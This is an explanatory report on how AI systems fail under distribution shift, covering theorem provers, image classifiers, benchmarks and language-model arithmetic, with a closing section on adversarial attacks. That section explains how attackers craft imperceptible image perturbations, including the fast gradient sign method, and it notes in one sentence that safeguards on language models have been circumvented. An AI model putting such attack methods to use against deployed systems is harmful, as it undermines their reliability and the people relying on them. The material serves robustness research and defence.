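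None of these choices affects soundness. A model trained on the wrong kind of problem may suggest useless steps, but Lean still rejects the invalid ones. Distribution shift therefore mainly causes the system to fail to find proofs.

Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, tested how small a change can cause this failure. They started with 75 inequalities that people can prove with standard methods and made two variants of each, both of which should be easy for anyone who can prove the original. For example, if the original is $x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy$ for positive numbers, one variant combines two copies, as in $(x^2 + y^2)(z^2 + w^2) \ge 4xyzw$. The other replaces each variable with an expression such as its square, as in $x^4 + y^4 \ge 2x^2y^2$.

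The table shows how many problems each of four small, open provers solved at least once in 3,200 attempts.

| Prover | Original problems (of 75) | Two copies combined (of 75) | Variables replaced (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 60 | 50 | 47 |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 50 | 32 | 36 |
| STP | 41 | 26 | 27 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 37 | 15 | 22 |

DeepSeek's prover probably did best because it was trained to split problems into parts. The others often relied on a Lean command that searches for a proof by brute-force algebra. Doubling the number of variables makes that search much larger, even though a person would see two copies of a familiar problem. Some provers described the right strategy in their comments but didn't use it in the proof.

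Zhao and colleagues also gave several general-purpose models a complete proof of the original problem, and the models still failed on many of the variants. The researchers then trained Goedel's prover on about 8,000 proofs of altered versions of 25 of the original problems. Its success rate on combined versions of those 25 rose from 4% to 56%. It barely improved on variants of the other 50, so it had not learned a general method for splitting a problem in two.

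These results are from early 2025, and larger systems have since solved far harder problems. But smaller provers still do much worse when the subject changes. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, took a model trained largely on competition mathematics and tested it on 400 problems in optimisation, the study of how to find the best value of some quantity. It solved 32% of them with a budget of 32 search passes.

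Li and colleagues tried to adapt the prover to the new subject by training it on about 2,000 formal theorems with proofs, which they had converted from two textbooks, but this made it worse. The prover learned to write steps in the style of the textbooks, and Lean accepted many of them, but they often led the search into dead ends, where it spent its time. Li and colleagues call this interactive distribution shift because it appears when the model interacts with Lean during a search. Judged by the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, the training can appear to have succeeded.

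One of their examples is an inequality for positive numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$:

$$\sum_i \left( u_i \log \frac{u_i}{v_i} - u_i + v_i \right) \ge 0.$$

Lean lets a proof split off $\sum_i v_i$, which is plainly positive, because the rule for splitting a sum is valid. But the remaining part can be negative. With a single pair $u = v = 1$, the original sum is $0 - 1 + 1 = 0$, while the remaining part is $0 - 1 = -1$. A search that tries to prove both parts are at least zero can therefore never complete the proof.

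Li and colleagues raised the prover's success rate to 50% by having it search for its own proofs and training it on those that Lean accepted. They then trained it to prefer steps that had led to a finished proof over steps that were invalid or had led nowhere, which raised the rate to 55.25%. The prover did at least as well as before on two general tests. The study tested only provers of about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so these percentages may not apply to the largest models.

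### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By 2026, the largest models were writing proofs about open research problems. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean versions of the ten results (Willison, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

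About 42% of the main results in the 700 AI mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In a formal proof, a wrong sign would normally make a step fail to match its rule, and Lean would reject it.

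Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean has not checked. Checking them by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

Someone also has to check that a Lean proof matches the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find it, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper, as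 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem may well be sound, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

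## How much worse do deep networks get when their inputs change?

When an image classifier's inputs change, its accuracy may fall by a few percentage points or almost to the level of guessing, depending on the network and the change. The wrong answers usually look just like the right ones, and most image classifiers have no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker that rejects a language model's invalid steps even when the subject is unfamiliar to the model.

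### Why training rewards accidental clues

A training program adjusts a network $f$ to make its average penalty on the training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty doesn't depend on why an answer is right. If an accidental feature of the data helps to predict the answer, using it lowers the average penalty, so the network tends to use it.

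Networks can learn shortcuts that fail when their inputs change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

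A made-up example shows why training favours this. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and 80% of A's patients have pneumonia but only 5% of B's do. At any hospital, the appearance of the lungs gives the right answer for 85% of sick patients and 85% of healthy ones. At a new hospital, C, 30% of patients have pneumonia and the scans don't show A's token.

| Rule | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy at C |
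|---|---|---|
| Judge every scan by the lungs | 85% | 85% |
| Answer "pneumonia" if the scan shows A's token, otherwise "healthy" | 87.5% | 70% |
| Judge scans with A's token by the lungs, and call all others healthy | 90% | 70% |

Training favours the third rule because no other rule based on these two clues does better at A and B. At C, this rule labels everyone healthy, so it misses every case of pneumonia. A test on new scans from A and B would still give 90%.

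A network can also fail on cases that are merely rare in its training data. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a small network to sort lists of four random whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. It reached perfect accuracy on such lists but scored below 10% on a test of ordering numbers of four different lengths, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Nine-tenths of the numbers in that range have four digits, so only about one random list in 57,000 contains a number of each length. An ordinary sorting program would handle both kinds of list equally well.

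### Networks with equal scores can behave differently

In the hospital example, the shortcut scores better than the intended rule, but in other cases several rules score equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the stars were larger. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

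D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score leave open which of several rules the network will learn. For a small example, suppose a model predicts $y$ from two inputs as

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and that $x_1 = x_2 = y$ in all the training data. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. Now the model meets a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. It predicts $w_1$, which might be 1, 0.5 or 0. The data give no reason to prefer any of these values, so the result depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers from which training starts.

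D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained networks that differed only in such details. The networks scored about the same on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which probe particular weaknesses by, for example, adding noise to the inputs. So even if one network does well in a new setting, a retrained version may not do as well. Expert systems don't have this problem, since two copies with the same rules and inputs will make the same mistakes.

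If the shortcut is more accurate than the intended rule on ordinary cases, the developers need scans from other hospitals, because more scans from hospitals A and B would not remove the token's advantage. If the two rules are equally accurate, the developers can pick the network that does best on a stress test without losing accuracy on ordinary cases.

### Three benchmarks from 2019 and 2020

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the best-known test of image recognition in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, asked how well networks would do on a new test set that was as similar to the original as possible. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The resulting set of 10,000 new images became known as ImageNetV2.

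Networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which had made deep learning popular in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance should change a score on 10,000 images by only about one point.

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their networks to the old test for years, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, scores nearly returned to their original level.

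*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to how Recht's team had selected images. The team had tried to match the new images to the old ones by the share of workers who agreed with each label, but with only a few workers per image, some hard images looked easy by chance. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points in Engstrom's comparison unexplained. The networks were therefore less fragile than the original drop suggests, though they were sensitive to a difference in difficulty that Recht's team had missed.

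In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by adding noise, blur, artificial weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, using 15 types of corruption at five strengths. AlexNet's error rate rose from about 44% on the clean photographs to 79% on the corrupted ones. The error rate of ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, rose from about 24% to 61%. ResNet-50 was more accurate on both sets, but corruption added about 37 percentage points to its error, compared with 35 for AlexNet, so years of progress on clean photographs had done almost nothing to reduce the extra error from corruption.

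ImageNet-C may be too harsh a test for some uses, because the network gets no chance to adapt. A camera in fog takes thousands of foggy pictures in a row, and software could adjust to them. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who make this objection.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected shifts that occur in real work. In one task, a network trained on microscope images from three hospitals has to find tumours in images from a new hospital. With standard training, accuracy fell from 93.2% on new images from the original hospitals to 70.3% at the new one. Another task is to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On a measure that gives every species equal weight, the score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100 when the cameras were in new places. The new hospital had different equipment and patients, and the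 new cameras had different backgrounds, but nobody had blurred the images or chosen them to fool the network.

### Vision models trained on the web

Newer vision models learn from huge collections of web images, many of them blurred or compressed. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen such images before. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with small stickers, and a third replaces it with bent vertical lines. The test uses five strengths of each distortion and 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

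| Viewer | Average accuracy on distorted photographs |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision network | 67.5% |
| ViT-H, another large vision network | 57.3% |
| Best of 19 people | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

ViT-H scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs, so it lost more than 42 points. It still did slightly better than the best person, although people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The drop is this large partly because Li, Klein and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard vision network would do no better than guess.

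The photographs still contained useful information, since ViT-H averaged about 88% after training on examples of the six distortions. After that training, however, the photographs are a less useful test of unfamiliar inputs, because the distortions are now inside the network's domain.

The networks and the people made different mistakes. When stickers covered almost the whole object, some networks could still identify it, probably from bits of visible background. Li, Klein and colleagues think the models are robust partly because they use many different clues. But using such clues may also be a shortcut. A network that recognises a boat by the water around it, for example, would fail to recognise one on a trailer.

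GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and stronger models have since replaced them. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software can use. They applied nine kinds of ordinary edits, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness. The models were generally not robust. The edits changed the embeddings and also made classifiers that relied on them less accurate. Further training made the models more robust without making them less useful.

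### Is the error too high before anything changes?

Lohn doubts that deep networks fit the usual description of brittleness, even inside their domain. He starts with safety engineering standards, which assign each function a safety integrity level that corresponds roughly to a maximum failure rate. In aviation, the levels range from about one failure in a thousand hours, for low-risk functions, to one in a billion hours. The levels for cars start at about one in a million hours.

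Suppose a network classifies ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour, and every wrong answer counts as a failure. To meet even the lowest aviation level, it could make at most

$$\frac{0.001 \text{ failures per hour}}{36{,}000 \text{ images per hour}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-8}$$

errors per image. That is one error in 36 million images, or an accuracy of about 99.999997%. When Lohn wrote, the best ImageNet networks gave the right answer on their first guess a little under 90% of the time. A network that Li, Klein and colleagues list at 90.1% would still make about 3,600 errors per hour, or 3.6 million times as many as the lowest level allows.

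This comparison is too hard on the networks in some ways. To do well on ImageNet, they must tell apart many breeds of dog, which a car doesn't need to do. A single wrong label also won't necessarily cause an accident, because the car can use later images and other sensors. Lohn notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one in a million.

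However, the mistakes may not be independent. If both sensors fail in the same heavy snow, they could miss the same pedestrian almost once in 1,000. Two pictures a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misreads the first will often misread the second. Lohn's calculation still shows that the network alone falls far short of the required reliability and that the designers have to get the rest from other parts of the system, but because mistakes can coincide, it doesn't measure how unsafe a particular car is.

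### Does accuracy fall gradually?

To see how networks perform outside their domain, Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and tested five standard networks on them. In most cases, accuracy fell gradually as the alteration got stronger. With increasing blur, for example, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Other alterations had more sudden effects. Many small patches also reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid about the same share of the picture, which matters for falling snow because snowflakes hide many small parts of a scene.

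Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 5.15% of words wrong on clearly read English, compared with 5.83% for people. On speech with Indian accents, both got between 22% and 23% wrong. With real background noise, the program still recognised most of the words, but it got 21.59% wrong, compared with 11.84% for people.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) found much steeper drops in a later study, *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They added noise to pictures of handwritten digits in ten equal steps, trained networks on clean pictures and the lightest noise, then tested them at every level. The table shows the average accuracy of the networks with standard training that did best at level 4. Guessing would give about 10%.

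| Noise level | Small network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 84.0% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 54.8% |

ResNet-50 was almost unaffected by noise up to level 4, but two steps later it got nearly half of the digits wrong, so a test that stopped at level 4 would have missed the failure. The networks that did best under mild noise were often worse than others under strong noise. More than 20 training methods designed to help with new conditions did not reliably solve the problem.

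Broad training helps mainly with the kinds of change it covers. Li, Hong and colleagues also tested CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions from the web. These models adapted well to many new tasks, sometimes with near-perfect accuracy, but a very mild shift of a kind rare in their training data could hurt them more than it hurt networks trained only on the new task.

Whether a drop in accuracy looks sudden depends partly on the size of the steps between distortion levels. In LAION-C, one distortion makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker. As it grew stronger, ViT-H's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.4%, 95.1%, 90.7% and finally 56.6%. The last drop looks sudden, but that step also allowed a much larger change in brightness than the step before. Smaller steps might have shown a more gradual decline.

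Average accuracy can also decline gradually while a network fails suddenly on individual images. Suppose a network recognises each of 1,000 photographs until the blur reaches a certain level, then gets it wrong. If these levels are evenly spread across the photographs, average accuracy falls in a straight line as blur increases. This gradual decline is a poor guide to how a car will handle the particular scene in front of it.

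Lohn is right that deep networks' performance doesn't always collapse outside their domain, but the 2023 results show that testers can't assume it will decline gradually. His proposal allows for this. Engineers would define several degrees of unfamiliarity, estimate how often each will occur in use, and set a maximum failure rate for each. They would then have to test the system at every degree it is likely to encounter, including severe ones for which data are scarce.

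### School arithmetic with small changes

Language models have a similar problem with reworded questions. GSM8K is a widely used set of several thousand school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed, though the strongest models did only slightly worse.

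A harder version added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell most for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 65 percentage points. It fell 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the best reasoning models.

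Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that chance could explain much of the variation between versions. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3 points, so scores from 84 to 96 would be unremarkable. The objection is strong for the small drops that followed changes of name and number, but chance does not explain losses of 17 or 65 points. The kiwi question gives no good reason to leave out the small kiwis, though a pupil might also wonder whether they count.

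Another team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles that get harder as they grow, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them how to solve the puzzle hardly helped.

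Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test caused some of the collapse. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to list them all. For 15 disks, that is 32,767 moves, too many to fit within the permitted answer length. When Lawsen asked for a short program to produce the moves instead, the models could write one. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the Apple team had counted the models as failing them.

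A small, constant error rate can look like a collapse as a puzzle gets longer. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, its chance of a perfect solution is 77% with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of the study. Once they removed the impossible river puzzles, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But part of the original finding held up despite the objections, because the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages.

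In a newer test, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues added one to six clauses to each of 50 GSM8K templates. One original problem gives the number of sheep in Seattle and asks for the total in three cities whose flocks are multiples of one another. The longest version continues the chain through six more owners. All ten open-source models they tested, including models trained specially for mathematics, became less accurate as the number of clauses grew.

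Some models left out a number from the final sum or counted one twice. Another mistake was adding 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 and getting 32 instead of 28. The researchers compare the omissions and repetitions with those of their small sorting network, which also sometimes made new numbers from pieces of the ones it was supposed to sort. They suggest that both kinds of model may combine partly learned skills unreliably, but they don't claim to have shown that the mechanism is the same.

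A simpler explanation is that longer sums offer more chances for error. A model that handles each number correctly 99% of the time will get 97% of three-number sums right and 91% of nine-number sums. The researchers would need to find a steeper decline than this to show that the extra clauses cause a further problem. They also didn't test the leading commercial models. A calculator adds nine numbers as reliably as three, so a language model that passes its sums to one can avoid some of these mistakes, but the calculator won't stop it from leaving a number out.

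### Puzzles meant to be unfamiliar

The strongest evidence that deep networks are not simply brittle comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation designs to measure how well AI systems handle new problems. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In May 2025, leading models scored around 3.0%. By September 2026, the best result had reached 95.0%, according to the table OpenAI published with its model GPT-6 Astra.

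If that figure is right, a model can now find rules for puzzles it has not seen before, which is hard to do with memorised answers alone. But developers had more than a year to study the format and practise on the public examples, so the type of task was familiar even though each puzzle was new. The rise shows that training can extend a model's domain very quickly. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on a type of problem that nobody had prepared it for.

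ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes game information to the model and sends its moves back. The model scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

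A system that failed at every new task would have scored far lower in both cases. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it. The lower score may understate what GPT-6 Astra can do with a good memory, but the higher one applies only to users with the same setup. Anyone who puts the model into different software would need to test it again, because the result is in effect a different system.

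The scores also don't show whether the model detects that it has misunderstood a game. A player in ARC-AGI-3 can learn from a wrong move and try something else, but a self-driving car that misjudges a flooded road may not get a second attempt.

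## What happens when an opponent chooses the inputs?

An adversarial input is one that an opponent chooses to make a system fail. Fog and camera noise don't target a network's weaknesses, but an opponent can search for the inputs the network handles worst. In image recognition, an adversarial input may look exactly like an ordinary photograph.

### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. If $x$ is the image, $r$ the change, $f$ the network and $l$ the wrong answer, the problem is

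$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). An exact solution is hard to compute, so the researchers found approximate ones by adjusting the image step by step, using the network's penalty for wrong answers to choose each adjustment.

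"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that, for every image tested, a small change could make a network misclassify it. AlexNet, for example, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

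### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a program multiplies each of its $n$ inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An opponent can change each input by some amount $\eta_i$, up to a limit of $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The score then changes by

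$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \eta_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert w_i \rvert \, \lvert \eta_i \rvert \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert w_i \rvert \;=\; \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The opponent reaches this limit by raising every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$.

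A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.01$, the score can move by

$$150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 15.$$

A picture that scored −5, a fairly clear "dog", would now score +10, an even clearer "cat", although no pixel had changed by more than 1% of its range.

If the same small changes go up or down at random, their effects mostly cancel out. With every weight at 0.01 or −0.01, the typical shift is $0.01 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}000} \approx 0.04$, nearly 400 times smaller than when an attacker chooses the direction of each change. A network can therefore do well on noisy photographs and still be easy to attack.

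A deep network is more complicated than one weighted sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most networks respond almost linearly to small changes, because designers build them from parts that make training easy. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how the penalty would change if each input rose slightly. The method moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the penalty.

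One deep network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These are silent failures, and a system that abstained only when its confidence was low would miss most of them.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produced error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet photographs for limits from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Raising the limit 16-fold barely increased the errors, which suggests that the linear account works best close to the original image.

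### Do networks use features that people can't see?

The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but not what the weights respond to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks use real patterns that help identify objects but are easy to disturb.

Suppose the correct answer $y$ is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and a feature $u(x)$ is a number computed from the image $x$, such as how furry the animal looks. The feature is useful if $y \cdot u(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but an opponent can change the images so that it indicates the wrong answer.

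To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For each training image, they picked a random target category, altered the image slightly until a standard network put it in that category, and changed the label to match. To a person, the altered images looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

A new network trained on these images got 63.3% right when tested on normal photographs with correct labels. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The new network must have learned something true about cats from pictures that looked like other things.

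The random relabelling might have preserved a little visible information, so a second version made the target depend on the original category; every dog might become a "cat". Anything the network learned from the visible animal would now mislead it, but it still got 43.7% right. This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes carry useful information. Like the hospital token in the pneumonia example, they seem to be clues that work until someone tampers with them.

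Some adversarial inputs don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some that don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because a useful feature should also help a network that learns in a different way.

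*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relied heavily on whiskers would usually be right, but an opponent could fool it by changing only a few pixels.

The linear and feature accounts are compatible, since a fragile feature could be a pattern spread thinly over thousands of pixels, but they suggest different remedies. If the fault lay only in one network's weights, averaging several networks might remove it. If the data contain fragile features, however, any network trained for accuracy will tend to use them.

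### Training a network against its attacker

Adversarial training changes what the training program rewards. Instead of minimising the penalty on the original images, it minimises the penalty on the worst allowed version of each one:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, $L$ is the penalty, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The inner maximum is the largest penalty the opponent can cause, and training adjusts the network to reach the outer minimum, where the average of that penalty is smallest.

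Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by attacking each image in several small steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) limited the change to each pixel to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and used ten steps of up to 2/255. If a step takes a pixel past the limit, the program moves it back to the limit. It then trains the network on the altered images. By the paper's estimate, each round takes nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

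Training against an attack that takes less compute can leave the network with no protection against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an experiment in which a network trained against the one-step method with a limit of 12/255 kept about 80% accuracy on ordinary images but had 0.00% accuracy under stronger attacks.

Many other defences looked good until someone devised a better attack, so researchers needed a common test. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if an attack tailored to that network does more damage. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a standard network classifies 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. The best network in the table, by Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies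 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones.

That network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports 75.28% accuracy under attack for another network, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, perhaps because of a later, stronger attack.

The protected network in this comparison is about six points less accurate on ordinary images than the best unprotected network, which reaches 99.5%. It trails the unprotected network it is compared with by only about one point, but it is larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of artificial images. Bunzel compared 184 protected networks with unprotected ones of the same or a similar design. Protection lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet with a limit of only 4/255. The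 protected ImageNet networks averaged 73.1% on ordinary photographs and 46.7% under attack.

Training a network to resist tiny adversarial changes to its inputs doesn't always protect it against other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption in that test, but the exception matters when choosing a network for use in fog.

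People don't get every attacked image right either. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, their average score on the whole set would be 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. Without those images, the estimate for people rises to 96.46% and the network's score to 79.49%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

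Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. Still, some of the remaining error clearly comes from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that larger networks and more data won't close the gap with any practical amount of computing. They estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. A better training method could change that estimate.

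Hostile inputs can also defeat the safeguards on language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes ways around the safeguards of every system the institute had tested.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

A good score under AutoAttack shows only that its attacks failed. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no change below a certain size can alter the network's answer.

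Some methods get this proof from an SMT solver, which searches for a small change that alters the answer. This works only for fairly small networks. In 2019, the limit was about 100,000 activations, the numbers a network's units produce as it processes an image.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a method that works for a network of any size. They make many copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and let the network classify them all. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy, $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. No change shorter than

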